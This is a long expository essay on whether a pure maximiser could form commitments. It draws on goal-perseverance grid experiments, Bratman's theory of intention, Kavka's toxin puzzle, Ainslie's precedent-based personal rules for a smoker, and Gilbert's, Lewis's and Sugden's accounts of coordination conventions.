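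Testing Owens's view would require removing the reasons for a habit and making sure the person knows those reasons are gone. The driver could learn that the bypass is quicker, safer and prettier, and then take the old road anyway. If her habit is only a stored choice, she should regard this as a mistake once she thinks about it. If she stands by it, we would still need to check that she doesn't simply enjoy a familiar road. Sarah would be a better subject, because she can regret what she loses by being honest, see no good in this particular answer, and still not wish that she had lied.

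## Walkers choosing between two equally good destinations

The driver's habit took hundreds of journeys to build, but a decision made a few seconds earlier can also keep someone on a route after a better one opens up. This happens even in a simple computer game where the player's only task is to take the shortest route.

### Two restaurants and a drift

In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, turned the story into a game on a 15-by-15 grid. Players used the arrow keys to steer a hungry figure to either of two restaurants in as few steps as possible, for a small bonus. In the first experiment, both restaurants were equally far from the start, at 8 to 12 steps. The researchers did not mention intentions or sticking to a choice.

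They also ran a planning program on the same game. It gave each move the value

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*),

where *s* is the figure's present square, *a* is the move, *R* is the immediate reward and *V*(*s′*) is the value of the best move from the square *s′* where the figure might land. Reaching either restaurant earned 30 points, each step cost 1/30 of a point, and *γ*, which discounts later rewards, was 0.9. Nothing in the formula records where the figure was heading a moment ago, so the program is close to a pure maximiser. It differs only in choosing with a little randomness, to allow for human error. The probability of each move was proportional to exp(2.5*Q*).

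Players knew that each step had a 10% chance of drifting off course. In the last of ten rounds, the researchers secretly controlled the drift. As soon as a player stepped towards one restaurant and away from the other, the figure moved one square the opposite way instead. This left the player's chosen restaurant two steps further away than the other. If the distances were then ten and eight steps, for example, the nearer restaurant would be worth about 14.3 points to the program and the further one about 11.6, ignoring later drifts and the cost of steps. The program would be roughly 900 times as likely to step towards the nearer one.

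The program never went on to its first restaurant in 50 simulated runs, but 35 of the 50 people did, and none of them had noticed anything odd about the drift. Cheng and colleagues call this *goal perseverance*. Random drifts in the earlier rounds sometimes had a similar effect. When a drift left the first restaurant further away than the other, people still went there in 12 of 14 cases, and the program in none of 10. Players who took more steps before showing where they were heading were more likely to persevere.

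Some of this might come from a tendency to repeat the last key press, like the habits without values that Miller and colleagues describe. Someone who has just pressed the left arrow and drifted right may simply press left again. Two later experiments are harder to explain this way.

### Crossroads and leftover dots

Cheng and colleagues next added barriers that formed a crossroads. One path led to only one restaurant, while the other was just as short but could lead to either. Twenty players took the path to a single restaurant 65% of the time when they reached the crossroads after two steps, 86% after four and 80% after six. The program took the two paths about equally often. Cheng and colleagues call the players' tendency *self-binding*, after Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

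In an online version, players took the path to a single restaurant 64% of the time after four steps, but only 34% of the time when they started at the crossroads. They seem to have kept their options open until they had chosen a restaurant. Another group saw the same barriers, but with the restaurants moved slightly so that each path led to both. These players had no reliable preference for either path, so the shape of the crossroads cannot explain the effect.

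In the last experiment, twenty players ate dots in a game resembling Pac-Man. There were always two dots on the screen, and a new one appeared whenever a player ate one. When the leftover dot and the new one were equally far away, players favoured the leftover one by odds of about 4 to 3 and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner. Cheng and colleagues call this a *temporal leap*, because players seem to have planned their next destination before reaching the first. But players had also had longer to look at the leftover dot, which could make it easier to head for even if they hadn't committed to it. When the leftover dot was five steps further away than the new one, players chose it only 17% of the time, but they chose the new dot even less often, 4% of the time, when it was the one five steps further away.

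Some of this behaviour is consistent with maximising. A maximiser can break ties in any way, so it could always favour its earlier goal when two routes are equally good. The behaviour conflicts with maximising only when people walk further than they need to, as most did after the drift in the first experiment.

People may do this partly because it makes them easier to predict. When Cheng and colleagues used another program to guess the figure's destination from its moves, the program identified people's destinations sooner than the planner's. A follow-up, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found that people persevered when playing alone in a private room, and more strongly when a person or an AI program played alongside them. Even someone sitting behind them reading a book strengthened the effect. The researchers suggest that people first needed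 commitment in order to cooperate, and came to use it when acting alone.

Other explanations concern the individual. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025) suggests that sticking to a goal may make planning more efficient, protect the goal from distractions and help maintain motivation. *Momentum and persistence toward long-term goals* (2025) models commitment as a kind of momentum that builds with progress. This momentum lowered people's scores in the experimental task, but according to the model, it could help them in more realistic settings.

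### What plans are for

Cheng and colleagues drew on a theory of intention that Bratman developed in the 1980s. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman treats an intention as a state of mind separate from desire and belief, and usually as part of a larger plan that the agent has only partly worked out. Under the standard theory of action, an intention can seem to be just a suitable combination of desire and belief.

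His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Having settled on this, he can stop weighing whether to stay longer. The intention also raises the question of how to get to the airport and rules out some of the answers. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he also plans to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab or a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. A person can want two things she can't have together, but *intending* both is a mistake.

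An agent with limited time gains from this because it can think in advance and act later, when it has no chance to think. Plans also help people coordinate. Bratman's wife can arrange to meet him on Sunday, and someone starting a book can make sacrifices for it if she expects to carry on. Neither would work if people kept reconsidering their decisions. Davidson had compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best at present. On that account, an agent has no general reason to stick to an intention if the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this leaves out the resistance to reconsideration that makes plans useful.

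Suppose a woman on her way to the theatre learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. If she had no plans yet and thought about it, she would choose the quartet. But thinking takes time, and she may have arranged dinner and a lift home around the play. If the time and the trouble of changing her plans outweigh what she would gain from a better evening, it is reasonable for her to carry on to the theatre.

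The walker can't carefully work out every time whether reconsidering is worthwhile, because that would use up the time she is trying to save. Bratman says that people mostly rely on *habits of reconsideration*, which lead them to think again in some situations and not in others. He judges such a habit by how well it serves the person's desires in the long run. In people, planning depends on habits of this kind, though it may look like the opposite of habit.

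### When the plan is no longer best

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a problem for moral theories that justify rules by their consequences. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences overall, but breaking a particular promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good. Someone who accepted the rule only for its consequences, and kept the promise anyway, would be guilty of what Smart called "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman recognises that his theory faces a similar objection. If a person sticks to plans because doing so usually brings better results, it seems irrational to stick to one when she can see that it won't.

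Bratman replies that his defence of habits covers only cases in which the person does not see that she would do better to change her plan. If it is obvious to her that the change would be worth the effort of thinking again, she must reconsider, unless she has some special reason to distrust her own judgement.

By this standard, a player who carried on to the first restaurant may have acted reasonably if they hadn't noticed that the other was now closer, but not if they saw the shorter route and ignored it. The experiment does not show how many of the 35 belonged in each group. Cheng and colleagues doubt that saving thought explains everything, because finding a new route on an empty grid takes very little thought. Spotting which path at a crossroads leads to only one restaurant also seems to take more work than picking a path at random.

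### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which changing one's mind is plainly the better choice, and everyone can see this in advance. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning and yours to keep whether or not you drink the toxin.

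| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to at midnight | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| You did not intend to | A day's illness | Nothing |

By the afternoon, a pure maximiser either has the money or doesn't. In both cases drinking only adds a day's illness, so the maximiser won't drink. It can work this out before midnight, and it can't intend to do something it knows it will decide against. It therefore gets nothing, although it would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars.

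Kavka rules out the obvious ways round this, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, signing a contract giving all your money to your least favourite political party, or paying a hypnotist to implant the intention. He admits that someone who took pride in always keeping promises to herself might be able to form the intention. But a pure maximiser can't value consistency with its past in this way.

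Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and that people can't command themselves to form one whenever it would be profitable. You have a strong reason to intend to drink but none to drink, so you can't form the intention, just as you can't believe something merely because someone offers you money to believe it. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, notes that such cases raise questions for a popular account of intentional action, on which the reasons behind an intention are reasons for the action.

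### Resolute choosers

Edward McClennen thinks that a rational person can win the money. A *resolute chooser* decides at midnight to drink and does so the next afternoon, because a policy of carrying out such plans makes her richer. McClennen thinks her midnight and afternoon selves have a coordination problem, much as two people might. He asks why Bratman, who values plans for the coordination they allow, doesn't agree. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) makes a related argument about groups. People who treat a shared rule as rough guidance rather than a real constraint have to settle for a second-best result.

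Bratman answers that by the afternoon drinking the toxin would obviously be silly, so this is the sort of case in which one must reconsider. He later also appealed to regret, an argument Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, finds especially convincing. Unlike a smoker who gives in to temptation, someone who keeps the million and pours the toxin away has nothing to regret. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* also holds that ordinary agents can't win the prize, and names McClennen and David Gauthier as the leading dissenters.

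*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from a more ordinary case. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and we would each do better by harvesting both fields together. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, and I don't care about you, so once you have helped me, returning the favour would take work and gain me nothing. If I always do what will be best from now on, I can't sincerely promise to help, and I am too poor a liar to convince you with an insincere promise, so we both harvest alone.

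Gauthier thinks I have misunderstood what my reasons are. He holds that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for a person's life, including the promises it makes possible, not just by the acts it recommends. People who keep such promises get help with their harvest. So it is rational to keep a promise if doing so leaves me better off than if I had made no promise. I need not keep a foolish promise to meet someone on a day when I should be preparing for an important interview. But if I offer $100 for something worth that much to me, I should pay, even if I find out the seller would have taken $50. By this test you should drink the toxin, since you would end up a million dollars richer and ill for a day.

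Gauthier considers the reply that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. You would gain by becoming someone who keeps the promise, but keeping it would still be a mistake. He grants that this is consistent, but thinks a theory of rationality should not defeat its own aim if a better theory is available. He makes a strong case that resolute people often do better, but it is less clear that this gives you a reason to drink in the afternoon, when all you have left to decide is whether to be ill.

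### Whether a maximiser could commit itself

A pure maximiser could commit itself in many ways, such as signing contracts, handing over deposits or protecting a reputation, because each of these changes the consequences of backing out. It could also hire Kavka's hitman if the rules allowed it.

A purely goal-directed agent could not rely on plans in the way that people do. It would have no need to if it had unlimited time to think, but with limited time it would need something like Bratman's habits of reconsideration. It might choose those habits for their good consequences, but whenever one of them kept it on course, it would be acting without comparing its options and so would no longer be a pure maximiser. It might still do better than an agent that tried to calculate everything.

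Resoluteness would change a pure maximiser more deeply. Bratman suggests that the designer of an artificial planner might reasonably build in McClennen's policy, because the designer only has to consider how well the system will do in the long run. A maximiser that could redesign itself before midnight would have the same reason to make itself resolute. If someone then offered to reverse the change the next afternoon, just before it drank, it would refuse and drink, whereas a pure maximiser would accept.

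## A smoker who treats one cigarette as a precedent

Kavka's toxin drinker faces his choice once, but a woman trying to give up smoking faces a similar choice every few days. Each time, she can tell herself, correctly, that one more cigarette will do her almost no harm. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that people resist this reasoning by treating each choice as a precedent for the next. He explains this entirely by predictions of future reward, which a pure maximiser could also make.

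### Why she changes her mind

People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, use a standard formula for this:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay and *k* measures how steeply the person discounts. This is *hyperbolic discounting*. If *k* is 1 per day, a reward loses half its value over the first day of waiting, but over the sixth day it loses only a seventh of what is left. Economists more often assume *exponential discounting*, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value every day.

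Suppose a cigarette is worth 50 to the woman, and the benefit of refusing it, which she will feel a day and a half later, is worth 100. When someone offers her the cigarette, smoking it is worth the full 50 and refusing is worth 100/2.5 = 40, so she smokes. Five days earlier, she would have valued smoking it at 50/6 = 8.3 and refusing it at 100/7.5 = 13.3, so she would have resolved to refuse. The two values are equal half a day before the offer, and after that she prefers to smoke, although she has learned nothing new about smoking.

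An exponential discounter would never reverse her preference in this way. Delaying both rewards by five days would multiply their values by the same number, so she would still prefer the same one.

The evidence for hyperbolic discounting is weaker than its popularity suggests. Schuhr complains in *Regulation of Choice Behavior* that many of the supporting experiments used imaginary rewards. The *k* in the example is also far higher than people usually show for money. On average, the people in Stein and Madden's experiment valued an imaginary $1,000 in about 266 days as highly as $500 now, which makes *k* about 0.004 per day.

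### Four cigarettes at a time

Now suppose the woman gets the same offer every five days and sees herself as choosing for the whole series, starting with today's offer. The table shows the total present value of each policy.

| Offers in the series | Smoke every time | Refuse every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |

The smoker prefers to refuse only if she counts at least four offers together. Today's offer favours smoking by 10, but the next three, which she sees from a distance, favour refusing by 5.0, 3.5 and 2.6, a total of 11.1. Psychologists call this way of choosing *bundling*. Bundling would not help an exponential discounter who preferred to smoke today, because she would also prefer to smoke at every later offer.

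An even better plan, worth 77.0, is to smoke today and refuse the next three times. But the next offer will be just as tempting, so she needs some reason to believe that she will refuse it.

### Personal rules and their exceptions

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie argues that people take their present choice as evidence of what they will do later. If the woman refuses today, she can expect to refuse next time. If she smokes, she has less reason to expect that, so she stands to lose much more than the benefit of one refusal. A *personal rule*, such as "I don't smoke", defines which choices she will treat as precedents for one another. Ainslie compares this to repeated bargaining between people, except that the parties are the same person at different times. Each would like to smoke now and have the others refuse.

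The force of the precedent depends on how much confidence she would lose. Let *p<sub>r</sub>* be the probability that she will refuse each later offer if she refuses today, and *p<sub>s</sub>* the probability if she smokes today. She does better to refuse today when

(*p<sub>r</sub>* − *p<sub>s</sub>*) × *S* > 10,

where *S* is the total by which the later offers favour refusing. With three later offers, *S* is 11.0, so one cigarette would have to lower her confidence by about 91 percentage points. With ten later offers, *S* is 20.6, and a drop of 49 points is enough.

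She can escape the rule by finding a reason why today's cigarette doesn't count, such as her birthday or terrible news. If she believes the excuse, she expects to smoke today and keep her confidence, which is the plan worth 77.0. But she may find an equally good excuse next week. Ainslie thinks this is why people prefer *bright lines*, rules that leave little room for argument, such as "no cigarettes" rather than "only when I really need one". Similarly, many drinkers find it easier to give up alcohol altogether than to drink moderately.

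Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, discusses Mark Tushnet's argument that a judge can always find some feature that distinguishes the present case from the precedents. Nozick replies that such a distinction at best allows a different verdict without supporting it. To support it, the judge needs a plausible principle that also fits most of the old cases and explains why the difference matters. The smoker's birthday exception might pass the same test if she had long smoked on birthdays and at no other time, but it would fail if she had thought of it only when someone offered her a cigarette.

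Personal rules can also become too strong. If any exception might destroy her confidence, the woman may be afraid to make even a sensible one. Ainslie thinks compulsive behaviour can develop this way. A dieter might refuse cake at her own wedding, or a miser might be unable to spend money on a doctor. A lapse also does more damage to someone with a strict rule. A smoker who gives in at a party may decide that she is hopeless at parties and stop trying to refuse there, so that she can still trust herself at home.

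### Bundles in the laboratory

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested the effect of bundling rewards on the choices of eight rats. One lever delivered 150 microlitres of sugar solution after three seconds, and another delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres immediately. In half of the 72 sessions, each press delivered its reward three times in a row, in six-second cycles. The rats chose the delayed reward more often in those sessions, especially when the immediate reward was between 50 and 100 microlitres.

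Stein, Smits and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Reward Bundling on Male Rats' Preference for Larger–Later Food Rewards*, gave rats one, three or nine rewards for each choice. Only the rats given nine were clearly more patient than the others. When those rats went back to single rewards, they were still more patient than they had been before the experiment. Adding up the value of a bundle cannot explain this, because the rewards were no longer bundled. Perhaps the rats had formed a habit or got used to waiting.

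Stein and Madden asked 252 people to choose between an imaginary $500 now and $1,000 later, or between the same totals paid in three or nine instalments. The average delay people would accept for the larger sum rose from 266 days to 443 with three instalments and 715 with nine. The formula's predictions were close on average, but individual results varied too much to establish a match. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, ran a similar experiment with 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. Bundling made both delayed gains and delayed losses count for more, and the effect was larger for losses. Doctors might therefore do better to stress the harm that builds up over years of smoking than the benefits of stopping.

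None of these experiments shows that anyone treats a choice as a precedent. One decision settled the whole series, so neither the rats nor the people had to predict what they would choose next time. *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, came closer to showing this. The researchers offered 30 smokers and 30 non-smokers four choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller sum of real money and a larger, later one. One group made each choice separately. The researchers suggested that a second group consider each choice as part of the series, and told the rest that their first choice would apply to all four. Both the suggestion and the compulsion made smokers more patient, but neither had this effect on non-smokers. The researchers had expected non-smokers to benefit less, reasoning that they already tend to think of such choices as a series.

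The suggestion is the part that tests Ainslie's theory, and the evidence for it is thin. Hofmeyr and colleagues had only 30 smokers, split into three groups. Stein and Madden report that an experiment by Kirby and Guastello found that suggestion clearly affected choices about food, but that its effect on choices about money fell short of statistical significance. The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* counts positive results in three of four bundling experiments, but that total includes experiments in which some people had to choose for the whole series.

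Schuhr also objects to the wording of Kirby and Guastello's suggestion. They told people that their present choice was "the best indication" of how they would choose every time, which nobody had established and was probably false. Schuhr is concerned with experimental standards, but the wording also affects what the result means. If people became more patient because an experimenter told them their choices were linked, they may not see such links on their own. Schuhr's own experiment, which used real rewards, found choices consistent with bundling.

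### Whether evidence is enough

Even if people do reason as Ainslie describes, they may be making a mistake. Palma (2000), reviewing Bratman's book *Faces of Intention*, quotes Bratman's objection that today's choice must cause later choices, not just be evidence of them. Suppose the woman's character already determines whether she will give up smoking. Refusing today would then be good news about her future but would not cause any later refusal, so she would be giving up a cigarette she wants just to get that news.

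Palma compares this with *Newcomb's problem*. A very reliable predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if she expected you not to take a smaller prize from another box. Leaving the smaller prize is strong evidence that the fortune is in the closed box, but it cannot cause the fortune to be there.

A pure maximiser could reason about such cases evidentially or causally. If it reasons evidentially, it weighs each outcome by how likely that outcome is on learning that it took a given option, so it can have reason to refuse the cigarette even if its character is already fixed. If it reasons causally, it weighs each outcome by how likely the option would make that outcome, so it smokes unless refusing has some useful effect.

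Ainslie can answer Bratman by pointing out that the woman will remember what she did. If she smokes today, she will face the next choice expecting to smoke sooner or later. She will then have less confidence in her restraint to protect, which makes her more likely to smoke again. Today's choice therefore does affect later ones, because smoking damages her reputation with herself, much as breaking a promise damages a person's reputation with others.

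This answer works only if she is unsure of herself, because someone who knew exactly how weak-willed she was would learn nothing from another cigarette. She must also not know which offer will be her last, and real smokers rarely do. If she knew that the fourth offer was the last, she would smoke then, because she would have no later choices to protect. Knowing this, she would have nothing to protect at the third offer either, and so on back to the first.

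On the causal version, a pure maximiser can treat its own choices as precedents, but it needs to do so only because its values shift as rewards get closer. It always picks the option it currently ranks highest, and its ranking on Monday differs from its ranking on Friday. A maximiser that discounted exponentially would not have this conflict.

### Keeping a rule for its own sake

*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) offers a different defence of personal rules. Bratman's example is someone who values working after dinner and so has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. During dinner, she briefly values a second glass more highly, just this once. Bratman accepts that a present ranking normally overrides an earlier policy, so he has to explain why hers might not.

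One of his arguments is that some attitudes have more authority than others to represent the person. Her policy has more authority than her wish for a second glass because it organises her life over time, while the wish concerns only this evening. But a miser's policy of never spending money also organises his life, and that hardly makes it rational for him to refuse to see a doctor.

Bratman's other argument is based on regret. The drinker knows that she will regret the second glass and be glad if she refuses it, and someone who plans ahead normally identifies with how she will see things later. A pure maximiser could count regret as an unpleasant feeling. If the smoker would feel it a day later, it would have to be worse than −20 to outweigh the 10 points in favour of smoking. But Bratman thinks that expected regret undermines the authority of the drinker's present ranking and isn't just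 another item in it, so someone who keeps a rule for this reason is not a pure maximiser.

Nozick departs further from maximising. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), which grew out of his lectures, he argues that someone who adopts a principle makes each act stand for a whole class of acts. For the smoker, this cigarette comes to stand for all the others, and some of the badness of smoking them all attaches to it. Nozick calls this *symbolic utility* and adds it to two kinds of expected value:

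*DV*(*a*) = *w<sub>c</sub>* × *CEU*(*a*) + *w<sub>e</sub>* × *EEU*(*a*) + *w<sub>s</sub>* × *SU*(*a*).

Here *DV* is the overall value of choosing act *a*. *CEU* is the act's expected value judged by what it would cause, *EEU* is its expected value judged by what it is evidence for, and *SU* is its symbolic utility. The weights *w* reflect how much each of these three should count. If the smoker gave full weight to causes and none to evidence, a symbolic difference worth more than 10 would make her refuse. She would refuse even if she knew nobody would ever offer her another cigarette, although on Ainslie's theory she would then have no reason to.

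Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, connects this idea with Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay on probability. Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs relies on *ethically neutral* propositions, whose truth does not in itself change how much the agent values a situation. For someone with Nozick's kind of principle, "I smoke this cigarette" is not neutral, even if nothing else depends on it.

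Nozick's agent chooses entirely by expected outcomes if she gives no weight to symbols. If symbols do have weight, two smokers could expect exactly the same future from a cigarette, and one could refuse it because of what it stands for, so she would no longer be a pure maximiser. One could count the symbolic meaning as an outcome, but then following any principle would count as maximising.

Facts also change symbolic value less readily than they change predictions. Suppose the woman learns that one cigarette a year would do her no harm, and has good evidence that she could stop at one. She now has a reason to relax her rule on Ainslie's account. On Nozick's, the cigarette may still stand for all the others, and she may still refuse it.

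## Two reasoners who must make the same choice

The smoker treats her own past choices as precedents. *Convention for One* (2026) argues that one person's past and future selves can even coordinate through arbitrary conventions, as the members of a society do. People use precedent to settle, for example, which side of the road to drive on. A pure maximiser can follow this kind of convention, because what drivers did yesterday is good evidence of what they will do today. It has difficulty when the other driver is also a pure maximiser.

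### Left or right

Two drivers approach each other on an empty road and cannot signal. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise they crash, which is worth 0. Neither cares which side they use. If *p* is the probability that the other driver goes left, the expected value of going left is *p* and that of going right is 1 − *p*. Each driver should therefore go left if *p* is more than one half and right if it is less. At exactly one half, the two choices are equally good.

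If everyone has always gone left on this road, and both drivers know it, most people would go left without a thought. Margaret Gilbert argues in *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990) that a successful precedent does not guarantee that rational agents will coordinate. Her agents are rational in the sense used in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. They make no mistakes in reasoning, use all the information they have and try to do as well as possible by their own ranking of the outcomes. Each knows that the other is like this, knows that the other knows it, and so on. But they don't know whether drivers like them tend to follow precedent.

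One of them might start by thinking that she should go left if he will. He is rational, so he will go left if he expects her to. To predict what she will do, he has to work through her reasoning, but she has concluded only that she should go left if he will. Repeating this reasoning gets neither of them any further. The record of past journeys doesn't help, because he won't go left merely because other people did. His only reason to go left would be that she is going to.

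Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, used the same kind of argument against the idea that rational agents have reason to choose whatever stands out. A kidnapper puts Sally and Joe in separate cells and tells each of them to press one of four coloured buttons. They will go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. Both then hear a radio report about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the clothes and the food are all red. Red now stands out, and most people would press it. But Sally has reason to press red only if Joe will, and Joe has reason to press it only if Sally will. Gilbert also imagines a broadcast saying that both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red would then stand out even more, but neither would have any reason to press it.

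An obvious reply is that the record of left-driving is evidence that something sent the earlier drivers left, since twenty drivers choosing sides at random would all go left only about once in a million times. That seems right, but whether it helps today's driver depends on what sent them left. If the earlier drivers were ordinary people with a habit of keeping left, their behaviour is little evidence of what a driver without such habits will do. If they were all perfectly rational, then either Gilbert's argument has missed a reason they had, or they shared some further tendency that reason didn't give them. Today's driver would then need grounds for thinking that the other driver shares that tendency.

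### When one outcome is better for both

The difficulty remains even when the two agents have an obvious best outcome. Suppose each chooses High or Low, with these results:

| | The other chooses High | The other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose High | 10 each | nothing |
| You choose Low | nothing | 1 each |

If *p* is now the probability that the other agent chooses High, then High is worth 10*p* and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better whenever *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. Even this low probability doesn't follow from knowing that the other agent is rational, because a rational agent who expected you to choose Low would also choose Low. If both choose Low, both do worse than if both had chosen High, but neither could do better by changing alone.

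If you know nothing about the other agent's choice, you might start from even odds. High would then be worth 5 and Low 0.5, so you would choose High, and so would anyone else who reasoned this way. This works well here but doesn't help the drivers, who would remain at exactly one half. Gilbert distrusts such starting probabilities because the other agent's choice depends on his reasoning rather than on chance, and he hasn't yet reached a conclusion.

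*Initiating Coordination* (Weirich 2007) discusses the same game with payoffs of 2 and 1. Weirich borrows *hyperrational* from Howard Sobel to describe agents whose only motive is to maximise utility. Habit, precedent and salience affect these agents only by changing what the options are worth. Weirich agrees that such agents are stuck. They can't even commit themselves to High, because a hyperrational agent does nothing to make High more likely unless High already maximises utility. A pill that made people choose High might be worth taking, but whoever took it would no longer be hyperrational.

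Weirich thinks less restricted rational agents can escape by forming an intention to choose High. Forming it has good consequences if the other agent can foresee it and respond. Unlike Kavka's toxin drinker, the agent would also have a good reason to carry the intention out. In his reply to Gilbert, *Coordination and Hyperrationality*, Weirich rejects her suggestion that such agents must first accept a shared principle. But the other agent still has to foresee the intention without communication, and Weirich assumes the agents start with some knowledge of themselves and their situation.

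Michael Bacharach proposed that people in this game ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". The answer is then plainly High. Weirich objects that this *team reasoning* can lead someone to act against her own preferences, which he thinks is hard to defend as rational. That conflict doesn't arise in the High and Low game, where the best result for the pair is also the best for each player. Team reasoning doesn't help the drivers, however, because left and right are equally good for them as a team, so they still need something to make one side the obvious choice.

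### How precedent could help

David Lewis gave the best-known account of how people can use precedent to coordinate their choices in his book *Convention* (1969). In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden retells one of Lewis's examples, from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone company once cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, or both waited, they weren't reconnected. By custom, the original caller rang back. Someone whose call had just been cut off remembered that this had worked before, had no reason to do anything else, and expected the other person to reason the same way.

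Lewis treats a precedent as one way for an option to stand out. He suggests that when people have no stronger reason, they may tend to choose what stands out. Or they may only expect others to have this tendency, or expect others to expect it, and so on. Any of these would be enough to get both drivers onto the left.

A driver who thinks the other driver is equally likely to go left or right can break the tie by following precedent and still be a pure maximiser. If the precedent is to go left, the other driver has a reason to go left too once he knows she breaks ties this way. But maximising doesn't require her to follow precedent when there is a tie. She could just as easily have had a rule of doing the opposite of what people did last time.

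Gilbert points out an odd feature of the version in which people only expect the tendency in others. Everyone could choose purely on the basis of reasons while wrongly believing that everyone else follows an impulse, and the convention would still work perfectly. She finds it more plausible that people really feel a pull towards what stands out, see that others feel it too, and have no reason to resist. Evolution could have produced such a pull, since it is useful to anyone whose neighbours share it.

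Gauthier tried to get the same result from reason alone. Applied to the drivers, his idea is that each should consider only two options, following the precedent or tossing a coin. Following is worth 1 if the other driver follows and one half if he tosses, while tossing is worth one half in either case. So following is never worse and may be better. Gilbert replies that a driver has reason to narrow her options this way only if the other driver does too. If he is deliberately heading for the right, following the precedent will kill them both.

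### Which past to repeat

Even someone determined to follow precedent has to decide what the precedent is. Sugden imagines a newcomer to Oberlin who has made four calls that were cut off. He rang back each time, and it worked. He could conclude that the caller rings back, or that *he* does. If someone else's call to him is then cut off, he should wait under the first rule but ring back under the second. Sugden also considers a custom in which the caller rings back only on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays. It could fit ten past calls just as well as the simpler rule, but hardly anyone would notice it. Lewis relied on people mostly finding the same analogies natural.

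*Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), by Robin Cubitt and Sugden, reconstructs Lewis's theory around this kind of inductive reasoning. People have *shared inductive standards* if they see the relevant features of a situation in the same way, draw the same conclusion from them, and have reason to believe that others have done so too. This would break Gilbert's circle, because the driver infers directly from the record that the other driver will go left, without first working out what he expects of her. She can then conclude that he has probably made the same inference about her.

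Writers disagree about how much of their reasoning people must share to sustain a convention. Campigotto (2020), in *Frames, reasoning, and the emergence of conventions*, reports Cubitt and Sugden's observation that no American driver has seen the whole country's driving. Each relies on a different sample, so their reasoning must differ a little. Campigotto goes further and argues that a convention can last even when people misunderstand why others keep to it. In his example, Alice and Bob meet at a bar every week. Alice thinks they are both enjoying a friendship, but Bob is hoping for a romance, and nothing that happens at the bar reveals her mistake. Similarly, two pure maximisers on a road could each believe that the other keeps left out of habit. Both would then keep left, and neither would discover the mistake.

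Sugden admits that nobody can prove it rational to project the past into the future. He calls the tendency to follow precedent non-rational, though not irrational. But he thinks projecting patterns that stand out has a good practical defence. Suppose you ask ten men at a lecture about their families and every one of them is his mother's third son. Sugden estimates that this would happen by chance about once in 250 billion times. You had no theory about third sons, but you would rightly suspect that this was not chance and expect the next man to be a third son too. Because so few patterns stand out to anyone, a striking one is unlikely to be an accident. *Salience, inductive reasoning and the emergence of conventions* calls this non-Bayesian reasoning, because it does not just update probabilities the person already had.

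This is a good defence of learning from experience in general, but it doesn't quite answer Gilbert. Her drivers can agree that the past pattern had a cause and still wonder whether that cause applies to the two of them.

### Sampling the past

Another solution is to have the agents reason less. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) showed that a group can learn to coordinate with only a little rationality and no common knowledge. Players drawn from a large population look at a sample of what others have done and choose the best response to it, without considering how anyone else is reasoning.

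Suppose each new driver learns about five randomly chosen journeys from the previous generation and goes left if at least three of them went left. If 80% of that generation went left, about 94% of the next will, and about 99.8% of the one after. A population split exactly in half initially has no tendency to move toward either side, but chance will eventually move it toward one of them.

Young's players also occasionally make mistakes or experiment, so a society can switch from one convention to another. In the High and Low game, this favours High. If everyone has been choosing Low, a single High in a player's sample of five is enough to make her choose High, because she will put its probability at 20% and needs only 9%. Moving a population from High to Low is much harder, because a player will switch only if all five people in her sample chose Low. If mistakes are rare, the population will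 therefore choose High almost all the time in the long run. With the drivers, it takes three mistakes in a sample to change someone's mind in either direction, so neither side has an advantage.

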